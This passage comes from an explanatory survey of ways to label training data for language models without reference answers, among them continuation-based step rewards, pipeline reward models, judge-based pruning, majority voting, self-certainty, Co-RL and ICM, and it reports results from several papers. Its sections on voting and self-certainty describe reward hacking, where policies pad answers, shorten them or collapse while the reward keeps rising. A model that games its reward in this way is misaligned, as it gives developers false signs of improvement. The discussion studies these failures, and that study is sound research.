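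*Math-Shepherd* then used the reward model to pick one of 256 solutions to each problem. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 500 MATH problems, the picked solution was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 39.4% for taking the most common answer and 40.4% for using a reward model trained only on whether whole solutions were right. In reinforcement learning, step scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while whole-solution scores raised it to 31.3%. *Math-Shepherd* also reports that its reward model beat one trained on PRM800K, a public collection of steps labelled by people.

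Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained process reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four data sets and tested each in two ways. In the first test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions, and the score is the average accuracy on seven benchmarks. In the second, ProcessBench, the reward model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score combines the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error with the share of correct solutions that it marks as correct. The table also gives F1 for the easiest part of ProcessBench, grade-school problems from GSM8K, and the hardest, olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

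| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Continuations (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judge model (same Qwen solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

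In Qwen's experiments, reward models trained on continuation labels were the best at choosing answers but much worse at finding errors than those trained on human labels, even though there were more than three times as many continuation labels. Much of the apparent conflict with *Math-Shepherd* comes from the choice of test. Choosing among solutions tests how well a reward model predicts which final answers are right, and continuation labels estimate the same thing. ProcessBench tests how well the model judges whether each step is correct.

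The agreement on answer selection is only partial, though, because even there the model trained on the original Math-Shepherd data scored slightly below the one trained on human labels. The differences in this column are also small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, better than all four reward models. The solutions came from a much stronger policy than those used in 2023, and this policy already got 87% of MATH problems right by majority vote.

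Zhang and colleagues argue that answer selection makes weak process reward models look better than they are. Policies sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a reward model that misses the faults is still counted as correct for choosing such a solution. They also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer appears. If a solution's score is the lowest of its step scores, the score from such a model largely reflects the answer.

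The results by difficulty fit the two labelling errors. On grade-school problems, continuations from a sound step rarely fail, so failure usually means the step was bad, and Qwen's continuation labels gave the best error detection. On harder problems, continuations often fail even from a sound step. On the part of ProcessBench drawn from OlympiadBench, the reward model trained on these labels accepted only 41% of fully correct solutions, compared with 97% for the one trained on a judge model's labels for the same training solutions.

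*R-PRM* (2025) accepts that continuation labels take a lot of compute to produce and are biased and noisy, and it describes the shortage of good step labels as unsolved. Newer tests also go beyond finding the first error. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, PRMBench labels each step for specific kinds of error. A language model inserts the errors deliberately and people then check them, so the labels don't depend on the model alone.

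### Keeping only labels that a judge confirms

Continuations and judge models make different mistakes, so one can filter the other. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A reward model trained on them found errors much better than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

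Hard and soft labels gave similar results on three million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering had halved that set. This is probably because soft labels still reflect how difficult the problem is. A step with two successes in eight gets a soft label of 0.25 even when the judge has confirmed that it contains no error, whereas its hard label is "good".

### Passing the result back through a pipeline

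In a system with several stages, a continuation can run from one stage into the next. *PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a pipeline for optimisation problems in which one model turns a problem described in words into a mathematical formulation, and a second turns the formulation into a Python program. A formulation counts as good if at least one program written from it runs and, where a reference answer exists, finds the correct optimum. Otherwise it counts as bad.

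This is the hard label again, and a wrong formulation can pass. Suppose the council has £6 million for electric buses that cost £500,000 each, and a depot with space for 20. A formulation that leaves out the depot still gives the right answer, 12 buses, because the money runs out first. With a budget of £10.5 million, it would wrongly give 21.

Fan and colleagues built preference pairs at both stages and trained a reward model for each. From 100 of their more complex problems they obtained 4,377 pairs of formulations and 59,549 pairs of programs. On held-out pairs, the reward models for programs matched the label 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 51% to 69% for those for formulations. The formulation models may have done worse because it is hard to tell from a formulation whether the next stage will succeed, or because their labels are noisier.

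With 32 candidates at each stage, the two reward models raised accuracy on the NL4Opt benchmark from 39% to 50%. Choosing at random among 48 candidates left accuracy at 39%, so the gain came from the ranking. In a separate test on GSM8K, where the first stage writes a plan, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 96.3%, and the reward model for plans contributed more than the one for programs.

Training on the pipeline's own results accounts for only part of this. With an existing reward model that lacked that training, the system already solved 44% of NL4Opt. On the 19 problems of ComplexOR, it solved three with that model and two with the adapted version. When the system could also debug its programs, it solved 52% of NL4Opt with the adapted version and 53% by sampling without a reward model.

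The reference answer is the most important outside signal. Fan and colleagues did not train without it, but their results indicate how weak the remaining signal would be. On IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems, 53 of the selected programs ran but only 13 found the correct optimum, so checking only whether a program runs would have passed 40 wrong answers. On NL4Opt, the same check would have passed 38 wrong answers and 50 right ones. Fan and colleagues note that the method suits tasks with an objective final check better than tasks where feedback is missing or highly subjective.

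Labeling would also take much more computation in longer pipelines. For GSM8K, the procedure generated ten plans for each of 7,473 problems and ten programs for each plan, or about 750,000 programs. A third stage with ten candidates would multiply that by ten.

### Scoring each stage when nothing checks the end

A report on buses has no correct answer to compare it with. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar task, in which a pipeline summarises a data set, draws charts from the summary and writes an insight about each chart. Five candidates at each stage can produce up to 125 reports. Since no program can check whether an insight is good, a language model judges the candidates at each stage and discards the weakest before the next stage begins. It judges each candidate without seeing what later stages would produce from it.

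Early pruning frees computation, which the pipeline uses for more runs. With the number of model calls held roughly constant, discarding 60% of candidates at each stage raised the average score of the final reports from 61.6 to 65.9 out of 100. Discarding 80% gave a slightly lower score of 65.0. Gan and colleagues suggest that harsh pruning removes some good candidates because the stage judges do not always agree with the final judge.

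The outside signal here is a small set of comparisons between sampled reports, made by four people with experience in data visualisation. The researchers tried three versions of the final judge's instructions and chose the one whose ranking best matched the annotators'. On the main data set, the chosen version had an average Kendall's tau of 0.55, meaning it ordered about 78% of pairs as the annotators did. The sampled reports were spread evenly from the lowest score to the highest, which makes agreement easier than among reports of similar quality.

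The comparison with people used GPT-4o as the judge, but the main pruning experiment used the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano, so the comparison supports the judging instructions more than the scores. GPT-4.1-nano also pruned the candidates and graded the result, so any bias it had could raise the final score without making the reports better.

When Gan and colleagues replaced the stage judges with random pruning in a smaller experiment, the average score fell from 61.2 to 58.6, while judged pruning raised it to 65.7. They conclude that unguided pruning harms quality, but discarding candidates at random should leave the average roughly unchanged, so the 2.6-point fall may be mostly due to chance. The gain from judged pruning is more credible because it recurred on five other data sets and with four combinations of models. People could barely distinguish the highest-scoring reports from different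 pruning levels, which suggests that pruning mainly removes bad reports.

No experiment removed the human check. Without it, the developers would have had no basis for choosing between the three sets of instructions.

### Using the agent's own answers as the target

Some tasks have a definite answer that the developer doesn't know. In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) train an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, using its own final answers in place of the missing reference answer. The agent tries each question four times. A separate language model then groups the answers by meaning, so "25 May 1965" and "May 25, 1965" fall into one cluster.

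Each cluster c then gets a weight w(c), proportional to

m(c) · exp(e(c)),

where m(c) is the share of attempts that ended in the cluster. The term e(c) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the retrieved passages support the answer. The weights add up to one. A turn, usually one search with the reasoning around it, earns

w(c) · [log p(c after the turn) − log p(c before the turn)],

where p is the model's own probability of giving the answer that this attempt eventually gave. The method therefore needs no extra continuations from each turn. A training run took 94 GPU-hours, compared with 77 for ordinary training on final answers. If all the weight sat on a known reference answer, the formula would reward each turn for making that answer more likely.

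A turn's immediate score can penalise a useful step. One of the paper's examples asks for the birthday of Zeinab Jammeh's husband. The first search returned passages that identified him, along with an irrelevant biography, and the probability of the final answer fell from 0.147 to 0.019. With a weight of 0.70, the turn earned −1.45, even though the agent needed his name to look up the birthday. The second search found the date but earned only 0.20, and most of the reward came when the agent wrote the answer. Training softens the penalty by also crediting each turn with the rewards of later turns.

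On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way gave exactly the right answer 36.0% of the time on average, compared with 37.1% for training with reference answers and 35.3% for a method that rewards whole attempts by how common their answer is. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the new method and ordinary training on reference answers both scored 38.8%, while a method that used reference answers to reward individual turns scored 40.1%.

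The remaining outside signal comes from the retrieved text and a separate model that judges whether the text supports an answer. When Hu and colleagues removed this check from the weights, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 34.7%, below that of the simpler method that rewards common answers. The differences are small, but they suggest that scoring individual turns helped little without some evidence about which answers were right.

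Even with the check, a wrong answer can keep most of the weight. Hu and colleagues prove that, at the strength they used, a less common answer overtakes a more common one only if its lead in evidence score exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between their shares. If three of four attempts agree on a wrong answer, the fourth needs a lead of log 3, or about 1.10. The evidence score can't exceed 1, so the lead can't either. At best, the check lowers the wrong answer's weight from 75% to 52%, and the turns that led to it still earn a reward. If all four attempts give the same wrong answer, it keeps all the weight.

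## Treating agreement and confidence as signs of correctness

A developer who has no reference answer can still observe how often a system repeats an answer and how confident the system is while writing it. Three labelling rules treat these as signs of correctness.

- *Majority voting* gives each attempt at a problem a reward of 1 if it ends in the most frequent answer and 0 if it does not. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a method from 2025, trains a policy this way.
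- *Self-certainty* rewards the policy for giving a few next words most of the probability as it writes.
- *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM) labels a whole set of examples together by searching for the labels that best predict one another.

All three methods assume that correct answers agree with each other more than wrong answers do. For self-certainty, the sign of an error is low confidence, and for ICM it is a label that fits poorly with the other labels.

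He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the self-certainty of an output y as

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) · Σ D_KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y_<t)),

where the sum runs over the |y| tokens of the output. U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, π is the policy's distribution for the next token, and D_KL is the KL divergence between the two. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 25% each score 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the sentence is true.

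Most experiments with voting and self-certainty use the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning and recompute it as the policy changes. ICM instead produces fixed labels, which researchers can use to train a separate reward model.

### When a vote beats a single answer

Suppose the agent works out the council's ten-year saving 15 times. Each attempt gives the correct £1.8 million with probability 0.6, and every wrong attempt leaves out the multiplication by ten and gives £180,000. If the attempts are independent, the majority answer is correct 79% of the time. If each attempt is correct with probability 0.4 instead, the majority answer is correct only 21% of the time. More attempts would lower the second figure further, because the majority in a larger sample is more likely to be the answer the agent tends to give, which in this case is the wrong one.

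Voting works better when errors are scattered. If attempts are still right only 40% of the time but the errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote about nine times in ten. A developer therefore needs to know how concentrated the errors are as well as how common they are. The vote count doesn't show this, because it is the same whether nine attempts agree on £180,000 or on £1.8 million.

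### What voting does to a single problem

Training on votes makes the common answer more common. An answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80% after one complete round and 92% after two, according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up always giving its initial majority answer, provided that answer stays in the majority throughout training. The result depends heavily on this condition, which rules out a correction in advance. They tested how often corrections happen by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on 25 maths problems one at a time, with a reward for confident text. On 22 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was correct. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to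 wrong.

Training on one problem can still help with another. He and colleagues trained separately on each of six problems where the most confident sample was usually wrong, and the answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. However, they chose those two from the earlier experiment, where the most confident sample had usually been right. The result shows that an increase in certainty can spread between problems, but it is little evidence of how often this helps.

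### How the training fails

In a larger experiment, He and colleagues trained the same model on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. On three competition benchmarks, voting at first matched or beat training on true answers. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, but accuracy eventually declined under nearly every setting. With the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

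Five rewards failed in three different ways:

- Voting and self-certainty declined slowly and did not collapse within the first pass.
- A reward equal to the probability of the whole output made answers too short. This reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so 100 tokens at 99% each score 0.37, and 300 such tokens score 0.05.
- Two rewards based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, led to repetition. They average over the tokens, so the policy can raise its score by padding the answer with words it is sure of.

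The size of the problem set also mattered. In 600-step runs, training with majority voting stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more. When He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly every initial majority was wrong, accuracy on two competition benchmarks still rose. They suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally, and the run on 32 problems did move it about half as far from its starting point as the run on 512. Small sets may also stay stable because the reward compares each attempt with the others on the same problem, so once all attempts agree, they earn the same reward and that problem stops changing the policy.

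This makes voting safer for adapting a model to a small, fixed set of problems than for general training. When He and colleagues trained a model on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition, its accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on a different competition.

### Which models improve

Voting can find the correct answer only if some attempts reach it, so weak models are at a disadvantage. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH problems. The first three rows come from *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The other four come from *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), which ran voting and self-certainty as baselines for its own method.

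| Model | Before training | Voting | Self-certainty | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.4 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 63.8 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.8 | 66.4 | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.8 | 50.2 | 40.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 53.2 |

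For the smallest model, Roy and colleagues found that early batches of attempts often contained no correct answer, so the vote could only pick a wrong one. They trained from easy problems to hard ones, added easier problems written by a language model, and ignored any problem on which no two attempts agreed. With these changes, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% on MATH-500, close to the 33.8% it reached when trained with true answers.

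In the same experiments, self-certainty raised the 3-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 5.4 points but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 73% to 27%.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report much worse results in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in maths or science. Voting gave lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as the policy converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

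These findings conflict with the table. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 6.4 points from voting in the *Co-RL* experiments, but Rahman and colleagues found that it did not benefit. The two groups used different problems, and when each measured accuracy probably matters too. In the table, voting brings Qwen2.5-7B to within about two points of the *Co-RL* method, yet Yang and colleagues also report that it was about 22 points behind on the same benchmark by the end of training. The table's figures seem to come from before the collapse. A developer can stop training at that point only by checking accuracy on problems with known answers. The stopping point may not fully explain the disagreement, since Rahman and colleagues describe most of their other models as failing outright.

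Their explanation is about how the model reasons before this training begins. They had a language model judge whether the written steps supported the final answer. In maths, Llama's steps often did not, even when the answer was right. Llama also fitted its training problems faster than Qwen but learned less that carried over to new ones. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Base on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems, after which it could learn from votes. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. The model learned more from votes when it was first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They used only worked examples with correct final answers, so voting succeeded here after an earlier stage that had used an answer key.

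He and colleagues likewise found that a model's starting point predicts how long voting will work. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on true answers. They propose using the time to collapse as a test of a model that takes little compute and needs no reference answers. But they define collapse as the point where the reward's accuracy drops below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires reference answers.

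### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

A trained model sometimes does better than its own initial vote, which would be impossible if training only strengthened each problem's majority answer. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) cite TTRL's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, single answers were also more accurate, on average, than the initial vote.

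They attribute this to the model learning from many problems at once. Each training step adds up the changes computed from all the problems in a batch and applies the sum to one shared set of parameters. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many other wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

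Suppose a batch of B problems suggests B changes of equal size, and the average cosine between two of them is ρ. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.) The total is then

√(B · (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

times as large as a single change. Wilson and colleagues measured ρ at about 0.022 for true labels on problems where the majority was right, and at about 0.0002 for the errors on problems where it was wrong. With 256 problems, changes as aligned as the true labels add up to 41 times one change, while changes as unrelated as the errors add up to only 16 times. The gap widens as the batch grows. Only the problems with a wrong majority contribute much error, which shrinks its share further.

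They then compared the update from votes with the update from true answers on five Qwen and Llama models, using the same samples for both. After correcting for the limited number of problems, the cosine between the two updates was 1 within the margin of error for every model. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The update from votes was still expected to make correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems.

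Other rewards did less well because they favour one kind of output on every problem. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, self-certainty had a cosine of 0.90, or 0.97 after correcting for length. The length-corrected cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. That fits the table above, where self-certainty lowered both Llama scores and raised the scores of all the Qwen models except the smallest. Random label errors again did less harm than systematic ones. Reversing 20% of the true labels at random left the direction unchanged, but reversing the same share by length lowered the cosine to 0.29.

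Rahman and colleagues found some support for this in full training runs. They replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is the label a mistaken vote would supply. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama's performance suffered once 50% or more were replaced, so a good direction at the first step evidently does not guarantee that the whole run will go well.

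Wilson and colleagues followed full training for only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and for 20 steps. Of 66 hard test problems where the majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct majority at the end, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Across MATH-500, training with majority votes as the reward raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, while training with true answers raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose by 2.6 points with votes as the reward and 9.9 with true answers. Training on votes therefore achieved 90% of the gain from true answers in single-answer accuracy, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy.

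This does not rule out eventual collapse. Twenty steps of 256 problems come to 5,120 problems, less than a third of one pass over the data used by He and colleagues, whose voting runs also held up during the first pass. Wilson and colleagues found early signs of drift. Errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they build up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

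The two accounts conflict over repetition. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worse when training repeats problems, because the same errors accumulate. In He and colleagues' runs on 32 problems, the model saw each problem about 600 times without collapsing, whereas training on 16,384 problems led to reward hacking after about one pass. Neither group tested the other's explanation.

### Taking the vote from another model

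Co-RL trains two models at the same time and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer, so neither can directly confirm its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues pair models from different families because these are less likely to make the same errors. Before training, exactly one model in such a pair was right on 29% to 31% of problems, compared with 19% to 25% for two copies of the same model.

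The analysis covers a simplified case with one right answer, one wrong answer and equal learning rates. A model that trains on its own votes ends up right if it starts with a more than 50% chance of answering correctly. Two models that train on each other's votes both end up right if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1. If Qwen solves the bus calculation 90% of the time and Llama 20%, the sum is 1.1, so Llama learns the right answer from Qwen's votes.

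Yang and colleagues give an example in which each model has a 90% chance of being right on half the problems and a 20% chance on the other half, with their strengths reversed. Trained alone, each model ends up right on 50% of problems, but trained together they reach 100%. Pairing helps if the two models' chances of being right add up to more than 100% on most problems, and otherwise it spreads errors. With chances of 80% and 10%, the sum is 90% on every problem, so both models end up wrong on all of them, although each would have been right on half if trained alone.

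In the main experiment, pairs of models trained on MATH problems, with one model in each pair seeing reworded questions. Co-RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven maths, coding and science benchmarks from 50.4% to 58.3%, compared with 54.9% for training with voting and 57.9% for training with true answers. Across all four models, the average was 49.8% with Co-RL, 48.9% with true answers and 47.9% with voting.

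Qwen2.5-7B did better when trained on true answers than with Co-RL on five of the seven benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. Co-RL has the higher average because of GPQA, a science test with four options per question. It scored 31% there, while the model trained on true answers scored 24%, about what guessing would give.

The advantage over ordinary voting is better supported. When Yang and colleagues trained both models of a pair separately on their own votes and then pooled their answers, the pooled accuracy was 2.0 to 3.1 points lower than with Co-RL, so the extra model and computation do not explain the gain. Across twelve runs, pairs that disagreed more at the end of training had improved more over voting. Even a weaker partner was useful. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when paired with the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model.

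### Choosing labels that predict one another

ICM addresses a different task, labelling a set of claims as true or false. A claim can be a statement about the world, a solution to a maths problem, or a comparison such as "report A is more helpful than report B", which makes the label a preference label. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score a set of labels by

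U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions.

P is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to label yᵢ for claim xᵢ, given the other claims and their labels. The weight α is usually 50. If four labels fit together well and the model assigns each a probability of 0.9, the score is −21. If one label is wrong, the model may assign it only 0.2 and the other three 0.8 each, because the wrong label makes them harder to predict. The score then falls to −114.

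Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, preferring unlabelled ones that are logically related to those already labelled. It can also return to a labelled claim and correct it.
3. It gives the claim the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and looks for one with a higher score.
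5. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. T begins at 10, so a change that lowers the score by 5 points is accepted 61% of the time at the first step and about 1% of the time after 2,500 steps. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

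The contradiction rule is needed because labels can predict one another without meaning anything. If every claim is labelled "true", each label is easy to guess from the rest. The rule prevents this because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be labelled "true". Without it, the search in the preference-label experiment almost always ended in identical labels. But the rule still allows every label to be reversed, since the reversed set is also free of contradictions. Only the model's prior understanding of "helpful" or "true" favours the right version.

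Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources and measured their accuracy on separate test sets. They used the 8-billion-parameter model to judge maths solutions and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
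| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

For Alpaca, each reference label used for training came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority decision of four people. So the model trained on ICM labels predicted a group's judgement slightly better than the model trained on individual judgements. On another task, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

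A control experiment gives another reason not to judge labels only by how often they match the correct ones. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and reversed some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models shown ICM's labels as examples did substantially better than models shown the randomly altered ones. ICM's mistakes probably still follow a pattern the model recognises, which makes the task easier to infer from the examples.

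### A reward model without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model. They had a pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of outputs by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, using a variant of ICM adapted to long texts. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes.

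The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were of higher quality. It also improved faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

The scores came from another reward model, the one used for Claude 4 Opus, rather than from people. If that model favors the same kinds of outputs as the pretrained Claude model that produced the ICM labels, the assistant trained on those labels would score well for that reason. The experiment also compares only the finished assistants. It does not report how often each reward model agreed with people on pairs of outputs, so a weakness in one of the reward models could have gone unnoticed if training never exploited it.

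### Simpler methods on the same data

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported that much simpler methods come close to ICM's results on two of the three main tasks. One of them has the pretrained model label the data without any examples, removes contradictions by keeping the label the model is most confident in, and trains on the result. This almost matched training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca but fell short on TruthfulQA.

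This is partly because the model needed little more than to see the format of the task. On Alpaca, its score with one randomly labelled example was within a percentage point of its score with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, it scored about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Using the model's own predictions as examples for the next round closed most of the remaining gap. Matching correct labels on these data sets is therefore easy, and ICM's success there does not show that the search for mutually predictive labels is necessary.

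The advantage of correct labels also grew with more data. The full GSM8K and Alpaca datasets have over ten times as many examples as Wen and colleagues used. On these full sets, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% within two passes. Nobody has reported the same test for ICM.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the original ICM results with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Identifying the peak in order to stop there would have required correct labels, which is also a problem with majority voting. Wen and colleagues had reported that a member of their team replicated the findings with separate code on a different model, so the method can work, but it seems fragile.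 ICM is also slow because each new label requires rechecking all the existing ones, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while one of the simple methods took 40 minutes for 1,000 examples.

The TruthfulQA result may depend partly on the correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues say the consistency check used them to determine which answers to a question had to share a label. If the model recognised one answer as obviously false, the check could then determine the labels of several others. This can't explain the whole result, because Wen and colleagues found that removing the check reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately.

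### When truth is not the clearest pattern

ICM finds whichever concept the pretrained model can most easily apply to the claims. Wen and colleagues showed one limit of this with pairs of poems, defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the pretrained model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. A council would have the same problem if its officers had unusual priorities, such as preferring short reports with no recommendations. Coherent labels from a pretrained model would reflect the usual idea of a good report instead.

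The problem is worse when another pattern in the claims is clearer than the truth. Suppose the claims are pairs of answers to questions about buses, with one answer in each pair favouring electric buses and the other favouring diesel. Labelling every pro-electric answer "true" produces no contradictions, and each label is easy to predict from the rest. If the correct answer favours electric buses on some questions and diesel on others, and some of the questions are hard, this labelling can score higher than the correct one. Widely held false beliefs could have the same effect, because a model trained on human writing can predict them confidently.

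*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes* (2026) deals with data of this kind, where the most noticeable consistent pattern is something other than truth. The standard tests avoid this problem. Shrivastava and colleagues note that in all the data sets they used, true and false claims were roughly balanced, every claim had an objective answer, and no feature stood out more than truth. They found that these methods perform significantly worse in more realistic settings.

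## Letting the system judge its own outputs

A developer can also ask the bus agent which of its two drafts is better. The developer can use the answer as the label or use it to filter labels produced by another rule. With the filter, the pipeline would keep a label that ranks draft 2 above draft 1 only if the agent, asked separately, agrees.

Both uses assume that judging a report is easier for the model than writing one. Otherwise, the verdict will be no more reliable than the draft. They also assume that the model makes different errors as a judge than as an author. An agent that left out the ten years because it misread the question will probably misread it again when it checks the figure.

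The filter shows how much the second assumption matters. In the earlier example, where 90% of first drafts were right, the rule "later is better" was right in only 31% of the pairs where correctness changed. If the agent approves 75% of the repairs and 25% of the damaged drafts, the label is right in 57% of the remaining pairs. If it approves 90% of both, the figure stays at 31%. The filter multiplies the odds of a right label by the approval rate for repairs divided by the approval rate for damaged drafts, so it helps only if the agent approves repairs at a higher rate.

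### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the first assumption into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's outputs, and let f[w] be the same outputs reweighted by the model's own scores, for instance by keeping only those it approves. The *generation-verification gap* is

gap = J(f[w]) − J(f).

Suppose the agent works out the council's saving correctly 60% of the time, and approves 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Then 69% of the answers it approves are right, a gap of 9 points over its overall accuracy. If it approved right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

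Song and colleagues show that training on the reweighted outputs improves the model by at least the gap minus any quality lost in imitating them, and that the gap is positive if the weights correlate with quality on every prompt. Both results follow almost directly from the gap's definition, and neither shows when a model's scores will track quality. Measuring the gap requires true quality scores, so a developer without an outside measure of quality can't tell whether it is positive.

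The experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers to each prompt. On maths problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or below under nearly every judging method. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen-2 on two other tasks, factual questions and four-by-four sudoku.

| Model size | Factual accuracy | Factual gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
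| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Recognising the right answer to a factual question takes the same knowledge as giving it, so self-judgement adds almost nothing at any model size. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model benefited from judging its own solutions. Whether judging an answer is easier than producing one therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

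The gap also changes during training. With a fixed judge, Song and colleagues found that it shrinks as the model generating the answers gets stronger, because the remaining errors are harder to detect. When Qwen-1.5 models trained repeatedly on GSM8K answers they had generated and approved themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to get at least one of many attempts right, probably because they failed to recognise correct answers they rarely gave, so training removed those answers.

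### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of how self-judgement can help. Training moves a model's probability towards the responses that the model itself scores highly, which the paper calls *sharpening*. Its theorems use the simplest such score, the log of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole response. Judging is easier than producing in this setting, because computing this probability for a given response is easy, while finding the response with the highest probability can be extremely hard.

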